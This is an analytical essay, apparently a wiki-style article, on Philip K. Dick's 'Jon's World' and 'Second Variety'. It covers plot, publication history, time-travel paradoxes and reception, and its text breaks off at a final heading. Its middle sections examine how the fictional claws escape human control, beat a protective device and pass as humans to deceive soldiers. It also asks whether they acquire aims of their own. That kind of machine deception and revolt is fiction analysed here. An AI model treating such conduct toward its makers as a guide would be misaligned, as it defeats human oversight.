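# Philip K. Dick's "Jon's World" and the aftermath of the self-replicating claws

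## What is "Jon's World", and what happened in the story before it?

"Jon's World" is a science fiction novelette by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982). He wrote it in 1952 as a sequel to "Second Variety", his story about a war in which self-replicating robot weapons, the claws, turn on the people who built them. The anthologist August Derleth published the sequel in 1954. It begins some years after the claws have wiped one another out. People have started returning from the Moon to an Earth covered in ash, and they want the invention that made the claws possible, this time for peaceful purposes.

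In "Jon's World", as printed in *The Complete Stories of Philip K. Dick Vol. 3* (1990), two men, Caleb Ryan and Kastner, take a time ship back to Kansas in September 2030 to steal the research papers of Schonerman, the scientist who worked out the artificial brain that later ran the claws. They get the papers, but as they escape, Kastner fires on the soldiers chasing them, and the flames kill Schonerman, who has woken early from the travellers' sleep gas and joined the chase. With Schonerman dead and his notes gone, nobody ever builds the claws. The war ends in 2051 after a counter-revolution in the Soviet Union, and the two men come home to yellow fields and parks where people in robes walk and discuss the universe. Ryan's son Jon had described exactly this world from his visions, which Ryan took for an illness and had a surgeon end with a lobotomy. Ryan's son and life's work no longer exist,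 so he wants to take the papers back and restore the old course of events. Kastner pulls a blaster on him, a shot burns the papers, and they land.

Ryan and Kastner travel back to get the artificial brain for worker robots. Some online summaries say they set out to stop the claws, but nothing in the text supports this. They bring the gas so that they won't have to shoot anyone in the laboratory, and Ryan insists beforehand that "Schonerman must not be harmed." He later confirms Schonerman's death from a back-page paragraph in a news magazine. The *Jon's World* entry on the fan site The World Dick Made correctly describes both the killing and the disappearance of the claws as accidents. At the very end, Kastner makes a deliberate choice to preserve the change, drawing his weapon to stop Ryan from undoing it. Dick leaves it unclear whether Kastner also means to burn the papers.

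### The plot of "Second Variety"

The war in Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) has lasted six years when the story opens. The Soviet Union struck first and destroyed most of North America. American disc-bombers, which had been circling overhead for years, came down all over Russia within hours of the loss of Washington, but the governments of the American bloc still had to leave for a base on the Moon in the first year. In the second year Soviet parachutists began to land, wearing the first effective anti-radiation equipment, and what remained of American industry followed the governments to the Moon. The Soviets had effectively won, though scattered United Nations troops stayed behind, hiding in ruins, cellars and sewers.

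The claws reversed this. The small ones are metal spheres on treads, with two spinning blades, that hide in the ash and attack men's throats. Automatic factories deep underground make them. UN soldiers wear a metal wristband called a tab, which emits radiation that disables any nearby claw. By the time of the story, the claws have been in use for almost a year, and the soldiers they protect think their side is winning but hate the sight of the claws.

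A lone Russian soldier then walks toward a UN bunker, and the claws cut him to pieces outside it. He was holding an aluminium tube with a message from the Soviet side, which wants an officer of policy rank to come over and talk about something grave. The Moon base approves, and Major Joseph Hendricks, who has not been outside in months, goes himself. The walk is only a few miles, across what used to be Normandy. On the way, a small boy with a teddy bear comes out of a ruin and asks to come along. He says he is David Edward Derring and is thirteen, but he looks about eight and will not eat. Hendricks attributes all this to radiation and six years of living in holes.

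Near the Soviet lines, two soldiers open fire and blow the boy apart, and a metal wheel rolls out of the remains, revealing that David was a claw. The soldiers, Rudi Maxer and Klaus Epstein, and a young woman named Tasso take Hendricks into a cellar and tell him what the message was about. The underground factories have begun to design new claws on their own, and some of these pass for human beings. Each such model is called a variety and has its number stamped on a plate inside. The First Variety is a Wounded Soldier on a crutch who begs to be let in, and the Third is the David. Once one David gets into a bunker, it lets all the others in, which is how the Davids have just overrun the Soviet command post. The tabs are useless against them. Nobody in the cellar has seen a Second Variety, but the numbering implies that one exists.

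From here on, the story is about four people who cannot tell which of them is a machine. Klaus shoots Rudi, saying he heard him whirr, but the body is flesh and bone. Tasso tries to persuade Hendricks that Klaus killed Rudi to protect himself, but Hendricks refuses to let her shoot Klaus. The next day the three reach the UN bunker. Voices on the radio, giving the names of Hendricks's own men, assure him that everything is all right, but when he orders them to the surface they reply only, "Come down." When he takes the first step down, Davids pour out, followed by Wounded Soldiers. Tasso stops them with a small, powerful bomb from her belt, and the blast leaves Hendricks with a useless arm and internal injuries. Klaus, whom they had left among the claws, comes limping after them. Tasso shoots him, and gears fly out of his chest. Hendricks concludes that they have found the Second Variety.

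Tasso now wants to know how to get to the Moon. Hendricks remembers an escape rocket hidden under a false well that opens only to his eye, and he raises it. The rocket has one seat, and when he tries to take it, she knocks him down with her pistol. She then offers to send a ship back for him if he tells her where the base is. He scratches a map of the Moon in the ash and gives her the signal, a sequence of red and green flares, and she leaves.

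Hendricks wanders back to the remains of Klaus and reads on the plate that he was a Fourth Variety. (The magazine text has the plate as "IV—IV"; the 1990 collection has "IV-V", which matches the "I-V" and "III-V" on the others.) Then a group of claws comes over the rise. It includes Davids, the Wounded Soldier and two identical Tassos, with a whole line of Tassos behind them. The Second Variety is therefore on its way to the last refuge of the human race with the landing signal. As the claws reach for him, Hendricks's one consolation is that Tasso's variety had built its bomb to destroy the other varieties, so the claws were already arming against each other.

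### How the sequel picks up the story

"Jon's World" builds on that last thought. In the years between the two stories, the claws fought among themselves until none remained, and the survivors on the Moon started to return. The stories don't fit together smoothly in places. Ryan dismisses the threat to the Moon in one remark, saying that a few claws did follow people there, but by then the defenders had identified all four types and were ready. Dick says there are a few dozen million survivors. Readers who finished "Second Variety" believing that humanity was doomed have to take this on trust.

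The dates also conflict. In "Second Variety" the claws arrive about five years into the fighting, but in "Jon's World" the war is still in its opening stages in the autumn of 2030 and the first claws appear in 2051. Schonerman is also new in the sequel. "Second Variety" mentions only unnamed technicians on the Moon who improve the designs, while the plot of "Jon's World" depends on removing one man's set of papers.

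Caleb Ryan pilots the time ship and works for the League. His son, Jon, is a blond boy who would like to go back in time and meet Pericles. Jon lives under watch in a glass-walled room in Ryan's large house in City Four. Kastner is a plump businessman who goes on the journey for USIC. He is also curious, because his family kept some illustrated books from before the war and he wants to see ground without ash on it. In 2030, Schonerman is a thin, nervous man of twenty-five with horn-rimmed glasses. He is almost unknown and has a bench in a government laboratory that was once a school house.

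USIC, the United Synthetic Industries Combine, is the company that finances and supplies Project Clock, the programme behind the time ship. It insisted on equal representation on the trip, which is how Kastner gets his seat, and it expects to manufacture the worker robots. Dick never explains what kind of body the League is, though it has guards, laboratories and a medical centre, and shares the project with USIC. Ryan counts the League and the Government separately when he lists what may have vanished from his world.

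### Writing and publication

Dick wrote the two stories close together. The notes at the back of the 1990 collection draw on the records of his agent, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency. The agency received "Second Variety" on 3 October 1952 and the sequel, then titled "Jon", on 21 October. Another story, "The Cosmic Poachers", arrived the next day. Dick may have finished each manuscript earlier, since the records show only when the agency received them.

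"Second Variety" appeared in the magazine *Space Science Fiction* in May 1953. Its sequel never ran in a magazine and came out almost a year later in Derleth's anthology *Time to Come*. *Jon's World*, an entry in a fan bibliography, explains only that the manuscript "somehow ended up" with Derleth. He had been editing anthologies since 1944, and his earlier science fiction volumes had drawn heavily on old pulp magazines. According to Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*, *Time to Come* was his first anthology of new science fiction. The hardcover was published in April 1954 and held twelve stories, with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, Poul Anderson and Robert Sheckley among the contributors.

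That book did not include "Second Variety", which may be why Dick pauses early in "Jon's World" to explain, in a few flat sentences, that there had been two wars, one between men and one between men and claws.

The paperbacks of *Time to Come* kept ten of the twelve stories, including "Jon's World". Author Wars' *Time to Come*, an entry in a book database, identifies the two that Berkley cut in 1958 as Arthur Jean Cox's "The Blight" and Evelyn E. Smith's "BAXBR/DAXBR". After the last of these paperbacks, in 1969, "Jon's World" was not reprinted for eighteen years. In that time, "Second Variety" continued to appear in print, and the same fan bibliography's entry *Second Variety* lists four books that reprinted it between 1977 and 1984. The table gives the main editions of "Jon's World" but omits a number of reissues recorded in Author Wars' *Jon's World*.

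| Year | Book | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | *Time to Come*, hardcover | Farrar, Straus and Young |
| 1958 | *Time to Come*, abridged paperback | Berkley |
| 1963 | *Time to Come*, abridged paperback | Consul |
| 1965 | *Time to Come*, abridged paperback | Tower |
| 1969 | *Time to Come*, abridged paperback | Pyramid |
| 1987 | *Second Variety*, in the *Collected Stories* | Underwood-Miller |
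| 1989 | *Second Variety*, first British edition | Gollancz |
| 1990 | *Second Variety*, British paperback | Grafton |
| 2009 | *The Variable Man and Other Stories* | Prime Books |
| 2017 | *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* | Citadel |
| 2023 | *The Collected Stories*, Volume 1 | Gollancz |

The contents list is a more reliable guide to finding "Jon's World" than the volume number, which varies between editions of the collected stories. The story was in the second volume in 1987 and in the third in the Grafton paperback. The 2009 book, edited by Gregg Rickman with notes on each story, includes "Jon's World" but not "Second Variety", as in 1954, according to the bibliography page *The Early Work of Philip K. Dick*. The current edition, Gollancz's *The Collected Stories of Philip K. Dick Volume 1* (September 2023), has both stories again and ends with "Second Variety" followed by "Jon's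 World".

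## How do the claws escape human control?

In both stories the claws begin as a last resort. In "Second Variety", the Soviet Union is close to victory when the first claws crawl out of factories deep under the Soviet lines. The factories once made atomic projectiles, and almost everyone had forgotten them. The early claws are slow, and the Russians shoot most of them. The best technicians on the Moon then improve the designs. Some of the new models fly or jump, and the small ones learn to bury themselves in the ash and wait. Hendricks's men dislike the claws, but twice one of them defends the invention, arguing that the Russians would otherwise have made it. In "Jon's World", which covers this more briefly, the United Nations also brings out the claws in a desperate attempt to avoid defeat, in 2051.

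The claws cannot tell one army from the other. They sense the warmth of living things and will chase a rat if no soldier is near. The UN therefore gives its own men tabs that protect them from the claws. Hendricks reflects that a UN soldier who loses his tab is fair game "no matter what his uniform." The tabs come from "Second Variety", and Ryan never mentions them.

People then withdraw from production, mostly out of fear. By the time Hendricks crosses the lines, the claws repair themselves and automatic machinery stamps out new ones. He hurries past a squat robot with waving arms, a type he has never seen. He has been noticing more and more unfamiliar types, all from his own side's factories.

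Dick never shows the moment when design passes from the technicians to the factories. Hendricks learns of it from Rudi, whose side found out about a week earlier that the claws were designing new types on their own. As the targets, the Russians noticed before the claws' owners did. In "Jon's World" Ryan says only that the claws began to make their own varieties and attack both sides.

In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea of machines that reproduce, Taylor and Dorin (2020) call "Second Variety" the most explicit treatment of machine reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. They cite S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) and John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) as earlier pulp magazine stories about machines that design their own offspring. Their earlier paper, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), observes that Wright, Campbell and Dick all use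 self-design as a way for machine evolution to speed up. In "Second Variety", less than a year separates the first clumsy claws from robots that can hold a conversation.

Klaus explains why the later varieties look human. The claws' purpose was to reach people, and each model got further through the defences than the last. Sentries could still shoot anything that looked like a machine, but soldiers will open the bunker lid for a wounded comrade or a starving child. The Wounded Soldier brought down the whole northern wing of the Soviet line this way before anyone understood what was happening. Once inside, such a robot kills with razors in its fingers. The David's teddy bear is also a weapon, and it leaps at Hendricks twice.

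Klaus says the new varieties also have a lead lining, which makes the tabs useless. He is a claw himself and so not a neutral source, but later events support his claim. Hendricks relies on his tab when he approaches his old bunker, and the ordinary claws keep their distance, but the Davids come straight at him.

### What does the replicating

In both stories, factories build the claws, and individual claws do not copy themselves. In "Jon's World", a column of identical robots has come out of one underground plant, "from the same dies and stampers." Neither story shows a factory building another factory, so the number of factories may stay the same however many claws they make.

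Dick went further in "Autofac" (1955), where the automated factories also produce miniature copies of themselves (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The SF Encyclopedia treats "Second Variety" as part of the same line of thought, with automated production applied to war.

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a general design for a machine that reads a description of itself from a tape, builds a copy and duplicates the tape, so that any change to the tape passes to later generations. According to Freitas and Merkle, only a few specialists knew of this work before a 1955 article in *Scientific American*. They guess that Dick had read it because he had written about von Neumann's game theory. Dick's factories may not work like this, since he never describes how they store a design or create a new one.

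### Claw against claw

Tasso tells Hendricks that each variety comes from a different factory and that the varieties don't seem to work together. She may be lying, but her account would help explain the scenes in which she and Klaus, both claws, accuse each other in front of a human.

The varieties can still hunt people side by side. Davids and Wounded Soldiers pour out of the UN bunker together, and at the end of "Second Variety" two Tassos walk up behind a Wounded Soldier and three Davids, showing no hostility. Hendricks believes the claws are arming against each other because of the bomb on each Tasso's belt, which he thinks an underground factory made using information about the other varieties.

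Hendricks has little time to check this. Tasso has used her bomb on Davids and Wounded Soldiers and has shot Klaus, but these acts also helped her keep Hendricks's trust, and she needed him alive until he told her how to reach the Moon. The other Tassos are stronger evidence, because they carry the bomb too and have no one to deceive.

In "Jon's World," Ryan stops the time ship on the way back to 2030, over a plain of ash in the last stages of the war, when the claws hold the whole Earth. Kastner sees a dark brown column on a winding road and takes it for men, until he notices that they are all the same. They are fifty or sixty Wounded Soldiers, each with one leg and an identical crutch. Kastner supposes that they lost their legs fighting among themselves, but Ryan tells him that the type was made that way.

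Then a group of identical young women in uniforms and boots slips down a slope beside the road. The soldiers scatter, some falling and dropping their crutches, and one soldier opens fire. A woman fumbles at her belt and makes a throwing motion, and a cloud of white light rises from the road. Ryan identifies a concussion bomb and takes the ship away, so Dick leaves the outcome of the skirmish open. He doesn't call the women Tassos, but the dark hair, the uniform and the bomb make it almost certain that they are.

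Taylor and Dorin find echoes of "Second Variety" in Anatoly Dneprov's 1958 Russian story "Crabs on the Island". Dneprov's inventor sets small self-replicating robots to compete on a desert island so that they will evolve into better weapons, whereas nobody plans the competition in Dick's stories. One of the robots eventually kills the inventor.

Ryan calls the fighting between the claws the major part of the war and says it was a good thing for humanity. By his account, only the few dozen million people at the UN base on the Moon survived. In "Second Variety", a few million people are still alive in Canada and South America after the first bombardment, and they must all have died by the end.

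The survivors never regain control of the claws. Dick mentions no attempt to shut down the factories and no new device to replace the tabs. People return to Earth once the claws have destroyed one another, and by then nobody knows how to build an artificial brain.

### A fault, a new aim or the original order?

The new varieties of claw escape human control by using a layer of lead to get past the tab, a jamming device that people wear. Dick gives the claws no programmed limit, and only the tab holds them back. An exhibition page from Vanderbilt University Libraries describes them as machines that "exceed their programmed limits," which sounds like a malfunction and is hard to reconcile with the story. No claw in either story breaks down or disobeys an instruction, unless one counts killing its makers, and Dick never mentions an instruction to spare them.

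The idea that the claws develop an aim of their own has more support. Hendricks wonders aloud whether they are a new species that will succeed man, and suggests that their "real potentialities" may begin to show when there are no more humans to destroy. Tasso, at least, can plan. She hides what she is for two nights and the day between them, bargains for the location of the Moon base, and pauses before take-off to praise the rocket's workmanship. The wording of "Jon's World" also suggests that the claws have their own aim, since Dick writes that they "had turned on their makers."

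But all of Tasso's planning is aimed at reaching the largest group of people still alive, which is where a machine built to kill people would go. The sequel also offers a small test of Hendricks's suggestion. The claws now have the Earth to themselves, and in the few minutes that Ryan and Kastner watch them, they march along a road and blow each other up. *Avoiding the AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on a philosophy blog, draws the sardonic moral from the earlier story that the claws prove themselves worthy replacements for humans by building weapons against their own kind.

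The best reading is that the claws carry out their original order too widely. On his walk, before he has heard of any varieties, Hendricks reflects that the claws rush at a man's throat because their designers made them to do that. Rudi, whose charred remains later prove that he was human, says more bluntly, "You made them to destroy. That's all they can do." Klaus and Tasso both say much the same, though they are less reliable witnesses. On this view, the claws' purpose stays fixed while the factories get better at achieving it. The tab and the lid of a bunker are both obstacles between a claw and a warm body, so the factories find ways to overcome them.

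This reading does not explain the war between the varieties, because an order to hunt down human life doesn't obviously cover other robots. Hendricks thinks of the claws as alive "from any practical standpoint", and if the factories classed them that way too, a rival variety might count as prey. Or each factory, working alone, may have come to treat the others' products as competitors. Dick supports neither explanation. No human seems to have designed the claws to fight each other, so their war is the best starting point for an argument that they acquired aims of their own.

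### Where the two stories conflict

The sequel's account of the Moon is the hardest part to reconcile with "Second Variety". At the end of that story, Hendricks is the only human known to have discovered what Klaus and Tasso were, and a line of Tassos is about to kill him. He never warns the Moon. When he asked over the radio whether his bunker had alerted the base, he got no answer, and the voice at the other end may already have belonged to a claw. Tasso has the landing signal, and once one claw is inside the base, it can let in the others.

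Ryan says that the defenders were ready for the few claws that reached the Moon, but he doesn't say how anyone had identified them. Perhaps the first Tasso did a good deal of damage before the defenders recognized her as a claw, or another officer got a warning through. Dick needed survivors for his sequel, but their survival robs the earlier ending of most of its force. Ryan also puts the number of varieties at four, whereas Hendricks, after seeing the plate in Klaus's remains, had feared that there were many more.

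Starting the two wars at different points cannot make the dates agree. In both stories, American disc bombs fall on Russia in the opening phase. The figures in "Second Variety", counted forward from the autumn of 2030, place Hendricks's meeting with the David in about 2036. By Ryan's reckoning, Schonerman is still doing his research then, and the first claws are fifteen years away. Even in 2051 they are only about a foot long, and Ryan tells Kastner that the human-looking types do not exist yet. The war of the original history must therefore continue for some time after 2051.

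The longer timetable in "Jon's World" makes the UN look worse than it does in "Second Variety", where an army close to defeat adopts a weapon and loses control of it within a year. Here, about fourteen years pass between the end of Schonerman's main research and the first claws. Ryan says that the government used the work only after long consideration and seems to have known about the dangers, to which Kastner replies, "But not sufficiently so."

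## Why do the survivors want the design back, and what does their journey undo?

In "Jon's World" people have already begun to restore the Earth without robots. Supplies come down from the Moon, and the inhabitants of the new cities, which stand miles apart, are slowly reclaiming the ash around them. The League and USIC want the artificial brain to speed up this work. Ryan imagines armies of worker robots replanting and rebuilding, and he thinks they could make the Earth fertile again within a generation.

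Shortly before the ship leaves, Ryan himself raises an objection. Nobody has managed to repeat Schonerman's work since the last claw perished, and if he and Kastner bring the papers home, he says, "We may bring back the claws." Kastner replies that an artificial brain need not be a weapon, and that people can use any discovery for destruction, as the Assyrians did when they put the wheel on war chariots. Ryan half agrees, then asks whether USIC has military plans. Kastner says that USIC is an industrial combine, not a government. When Ryan observes that such a weapon would secure the company's advantage for a long time, Kastner answers that it is strong enough already. Ryan, anxious to start, drops the subject.

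Kastner has a point about the brain. Unlike the UN in 2051, the survivors have no enemy, and USIC would use its robots to plant fields. If the claws went wrong by applying their original order too broadly, a different order should produce much safer machines. A farm robot that overdid its job might still do harm, but it would have no reason to hunt people into their bunkers.

The wheel is a poor comparison, though, because the factories in the original history began to design new varieties of claw by themselves. Kastner doesn't say who would design the worker robots or how anyone would stop them. Building enough robots to replant a planet would presumably require automatic factories too. And if the war between the varieties means that machines with this kind of brain can acquire aims of their own, Ryan's fear applies to the worker robots as well.

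The fact that USIC is a company offers little reassurance, since a company can sell weapons or lose control of its products. Kastner also has more at stake than he admits. Once he has the papers in his briefcase, he says that they "will set up USIC forever" and that the League can expect whatever aid it wants, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance. Neither man proposes a safeguard, and they discuss the dangers for perhaps a minute, whereas the government in the original history considered them at length and still went ahead.

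They also take a more immediate risk on the way by stopping to watch the claws from the air. Kastner worries that the claws might capture the ship and use it to reach the present. Ryan doubts it because the claws are busy with each other, but the stop serves little purpose beyond testing the ship and satisfying his curiosity.

### From Kansas to 2051

The travellers first land at night, near a barracks. They burst in and fire until the soldiers inside are charred heaps on the floor, and neither man wonders how these deaths might change history. Ryan works out from a wall map that Schonerman is only a few miles away. He learns from newspapers on the table that the date is 21 September 2030, a few months earlier than he had intended.

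Arriving early makes the theft easier. Later the Government will keep Schonerman in an underground laboratory under constant guard, but for now he walks to work like everyone else and is required to leave his papers at his bench. Ryan and Kastner pose as FBI men, release the sleep gas and take everything on the bench and in the drawer. But Ryan has said that Schonerman did most of his work between 2030 and 2037, so the stolen papers may contain only the beginnings of the artificial brain, a problem Dick never raises.

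Ryan does not ask himself whether the raid was part of history until he recognizes the burning man on the hillside. He knows of no record that Schonerman was ever hurt. But the plan would have changed the past even if no one had been hurt, because it took the papers out of 2030 and left Schonerman to start again. Ryan seems to have assumed, without thinking about it, that Schonerman could recreate them from memory.

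The ship stops again in early October outside Des Moines, which Russian missiles have wrecked, and Ryan steals a news magazine from a boarded-up newsstand. A paragraph on a back page blames the raid on Soviet agents, praises the alert guards who drove them off and reports the deaths of two guards and one worker. Dick's quotation from the article breaks off before any names, but Ryan reads to the end and announces that Schonerman is dead. The quoted part doesn't mention missing papers. Ryan concludes that the Government won't know the work existed, although Schonerman had colleagues nearby and presumably someone to report to.

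Ryan picks 2051, the year of the first claws, for the next stop. He and Kastner meet a truckload of soldiers, who laugh at their drawn guns and tell them that the war ended a week ago. The UN was almost finished when a counter-revolution broke out in the Soviet Union, where it had been dropping agents and supplies for months. The Soviets were far weaker than anyone had realized. When Ryan asks about mechanical killers, the soldiers back away. Then one of them guesses that he means Dowling's mine. Dowling, an English physicist, had experimented with self-governing robot mines, but they couldn't repair themselves, so the Government abandoned them and stepped up its propaganda work, which the officer in charge says is why the war is over.

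This is one soldier's opinion, but it gives the altered history a cause beyond the absence of claws. The Government still wanted a weapon that could run itself, and gave up on one only because the mines lacked an ability that the claws had. The officer's account also casts doubt on the original decision to release the claws. The UN saw them as its last chance to avoid defeat, but in the altered history the enemy collapses in the same year without them. We can't know whether more propaganda would have had the same effect in the original history.

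On the way home Kastner attributes all of this to Schonerman's death. Ryan corrects him, saying it happened because the Government never got Schonerman's papers and so had no method for building an artificial brain. Kastner thinks this amounts to the same thing, but Ryan sees a practical difference, because they can't give Schonerman back to the Government but could still give it the papers, which are in Kastner's briefcase.

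The dates weaken Ryan's case. If most of the research had yet to be done in September 2030, the man who was going to do it mattered more than his notes from that month. Ryan himself had acted on this view when he ruled out blasters in the laboratory. Another scientist might have finished the work from the notes, but Ryan has no evidence that anyone could.

### Would somebody else have built the brain?

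After reading the magazine, Ryan at first suggests that another scientist may cover the same ground and that the change may "rectify itself". He stops in 2051 to check, but the soldiers there, twenty-one years after the raid, have never heard of such a weapon. In the original history, too, the survivors can build a time ship but not an artificial brain, and Dick doesn't explain why the wrecks of the claws don't help them.

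The idea that one man's notes could decide so much conflicts with a long tradition in the study of science. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) described discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. He could draw on a list of some 150 independent discoveries and inventions that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. On this view, Schonerman's death should only have delayed the artificial brain.

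Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of famous cases cannot show how often independent discovery happens. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects end that way. A study of protein structures put the rate of independent discovery at 2.9%. Clancy uses such figures to estimate roughly how likely rediscovery is. If p is the chance that somebody else publishes the idea in any one year, the chance that nobody does for twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰. With p at 2 to 3%, that chance is 54 to 67%. Ideas that look important in advance attract more researchers, so p may be higher for them. If p is 10%, the chance drops to 12%.

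The gap in "Jon's World" is twenty-one years, which fits the sum almost exactly. The right rate depends on what sort of idea the artificial brain was. In 2030 Schonerman is unpublished and almost unknown, which suggests a low rate. But the Government later came to treat him as its most valuable researcher, and Dowling's mines show that demand for self-governing weapons continued after his death, so a rate nearer 10% seems fairer by the 2040s. Even if that rate had applied from the start, Dick's outcome would have had about one chance in nine, which is unlikely but not absurd.

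The war may improve those odds. Clancy cites research showing that during the First World War, scientists cited recent enemy work 85% less and the two sides drifted towards different topics. The altered history also doesn't support the argument by Hendricks's men that the Russians would have made the claws if their own side hadn't. The Soviets had the same twenty-one years, and the soldiers who have just finished fighting them know of no such weapon.

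More recent evidence favours Merton. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for papers that had displaced the work they built on. Their measure is D = (i − j) / (i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. A high score means later researchers cite the new paper and leave out its predecessors. Li, Lin and Wu grouped 12,564 influential, high-scoring papers by the predecessor each had displaced. Breakthroughs often came in such groups, and large groups were more common than Merton's statistical model, a Poisson distribution, predicts.

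But two papers in a group need not contain the same invention. Li and colleagues give the example of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, one with a formal calculus and the other with an imaginary machine. Someone could likewise have arrived at an artificial brain that looked nothing like Schonerman's. Li and colleagues also accept that funding and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens, and the plot depends only on timing. Even if someone works out the brain a year after the war ends, the UN no longer has a reason to build claws.

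### Who sent the killers?

In the altered history, nobody builds a time ship to send Ryan and Kastner to Kansas. The League and USIC do not exist, and Jon saw no factories in his visions. But without their journey, nobody kills Schonerman, and he lives to make the claws possible. Neither traveller mentions this contradiction. It is a form of the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents his own birth by killing his grandfather.

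The philosopher Lewis (1976) gave the classic answer in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*. He distinguishes external time, which is time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what his wristwatch measures. In Ryan's personal time, the raid comes after he has read about Schonerman's later life, but in external time it comes before that life has happened. For Lewis, the 2030 in which Schonerman lived and the 2030 in which he died would be the same year, visited twice, just as a railway line that loops over itself may cross one trestle twice. His example is Tim, who travels back to 1920 to kill his grandfather and lies in wait for him one day in 1921. Tim has a good rifle and a clear shot, so he is able to kill him in the ordinary sense, but he will not, because Grandfather died in bed in 1957.

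If there is only one course of events in "Jon's World", Schonerman either dies in September 2030 or lives to see the claws turn on everyone. In the original history he lives, and reports say that he became greatly embittered. A consistent version of the story would therefore have him survive Kastner's shot. Dick instead has him live in the original history and die when Kastner shoots him.

The contradiction disappears if there are two histories. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Wasserman, 2026), a review written fifty years after Lewis's paper, describes a model in which a second dimension of time allows several world histories to exist side by side. Wasserman traces related ideas back to at least 1935, before Dick wrote "Jon's World". Lewis had set the model aside because a traveller who reaches a parallel history has not visited his own past.

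In a 2017 article on time travel plots, published in the MOSF Journal of Science Fiction, Morgan Luck works out what this would mean for fictional characters. A traveller who goes back arrives in a second universe, identical to the first up to that moment. He can never return to the universe he left, and nobody from there can follow him. On this account, the killers can come from the universe in which Schonerman lived.

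Jon's fate changes too, because he is left behind rather than erased. Before boarding, Ryan asks Timmer, the League's medical director, to name a protector for Jon if the ship doesn't come back on schedule. In this version it doesn't, and Timmer has to name one. USIC never gets the papers, and everyone the claws killed in that universe is still dead. Taking the papers back would not help Ryan either, since another trip into the past would put him in yet another universe. He might live to see a boy just like Jon there, but he could not get back to his own son.

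Parts of Dick's text suit this reading, such as Jon's insistence that the other world is "always there" and very close by. But Jon also feels his own surroundings becoming less real as the other world grows, and Dick compares the change to a tidal wave that alters one period after another. That sounds more like a single world in which a change to the past destroys everything after it and new events take its place. Such a model needs a second dimension of time to keep the destroyed version apart from its replacement. Ryan clearly believes something like this, because he thinks of Jon as snuffed out.

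### Jon's visions

Ryan loses most of his son before the ship leaves. In the latest attack, Grant, the old man who looks after Jon, finds him on the floor, blue in the face and breathing irregularly. When the spasms pass, Jon talks without pause, and his face glows. He dislikes the word "attacks" but won't say what they are until Ryan hints that he may otherwise miss seeing the time ship. He says he sees yellow fields, endless parks, little wooden houses and clear oceans, with animals everywhere and no cities. People in robes grow their food and talk about the universe. Jon thumps the wall of his room to make the point that all this is more real to him than the wall.

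Ryan asks Jon to show that his experience isn't a hallucination. He says Jon has only his own inner sense to go on and asks how anyone could test that empirically. Jon replies that perhaps nobody can and that he doesn't care. His father sees a relapse into myth and religion, just when people seemed to have stopped preferring illusion to reality. He leaves the room and calls Timmer from his ship to arrange the lobotomy they had discussed several months earlier, without having told Jon or Grant what he intends.

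The demand for evidence is reasonable, because Jon's convulsions are getting worse and his father, Ryan, may not survive the journey. But Ryan treats a lack of proof as proof of illness and orders an irreversible lobotomy. Afterward Jon sits in a corner with dull eyes and answers "Fine" and "Yes". The fan site's entry *Jon's World* describes the lobotomy as an extreme but successful "solution", and it does stop the visions. It also ends Jon's excitement about the time ship, which he now watches without expression while his father and Kastner discuss whether they might bring back the claws.

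When the ship comes out over yellow fields, Kastner recognizes the scene from the visions and remarks that Jon was extremely accurate. Ryan wants to turn round at once and give the papers to the Government of 2030. He admits they can't recreate the situation exactly, but he thinks handing them over will restore "all the relevant factors."

Returning the papers probably wouldn't restore Jon. His birth depended on who survived two wars and who met afterwards, and a Government working from early notes without Schonerman could hardly repeat all of that. Success would also bring back the war with the claws, and Ryan does not mention the people it killed. Before they left, he feared that the papers might bring back the claws, but now he wants to use them to do so. Kastner, who had dismissed the danger, draws a blaster to stop him.

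Ryan knocks Kastner down and the papers scatter. Ryan is on his knees gathering them when Kastner, red in the face and fumbling, recovers the weapon. Ryan almost laughs at him. Then Kastner fires, and Schonerman's papers burn to ash on the floor of the ship. Kastner says he is sorry and suggests that they land.

Their journey prevents the war with the claws, and the Earth is green again without a single worker robot. The bibliography on Philip K. Dick Fans calls the change, for once, a good one. But if Ryan is right about erasure, the change eliminated not only Jon but also all the inhabitants of the Fifty Cities and anyone still on the Moon, who had no say in it. Ryan grieves for his son and his work. Kastner has lost his company and whatever family he had, but he seems quite cheerful and names the pepper trees and evergreens outside, which he knows from picture books at home. None of the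 people in robes speaks, so the reader has to infer their happiness from the scenery.

Kastner attributes the visions to a "parallel time sense", an awareness of other possible futures. He says Jon's visions became more real every day, as the time ship itself did. He suggests that medieval saints may also have seen other courses of time, worse ones in their visions of hell and better ones in their visions of heaven, with Kastner's own world somewhere in the middle. A vision of an eternal, unchanging world might be a glimpse of what Ryan calls non-time, the blankness outside the ship's window between stops.

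The theory fits the timing of Jon's attacks, but it doesn't explain why only he had them, and the lobotomy ended the one case anyone could have studied. On the outward journey, Ryan told Kastner that questions about the purpose of time were meaningless because no empirical investigation could settle them, but now he just nods. Kastner, who has always liked "metaphysical things", picks up his briefcase and heads for the hatch to find people to discuss them with.

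## How have readers and critics received the story?

Critics have written very little about "Jon's World", though people have been reading it for more than seventy years. On the fan bibliography's page for the story, the compiler reported finding no comments on it, which seemed surprising for a sequel to "Second Variety", and gave it four of the site's rating marks. That page's list of printings ends in 1987. Since then, a trade review has mentioned the story in a single clause, a ranking has included it, and a few readers have commented on it online.

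### From 1954 to the 1980s

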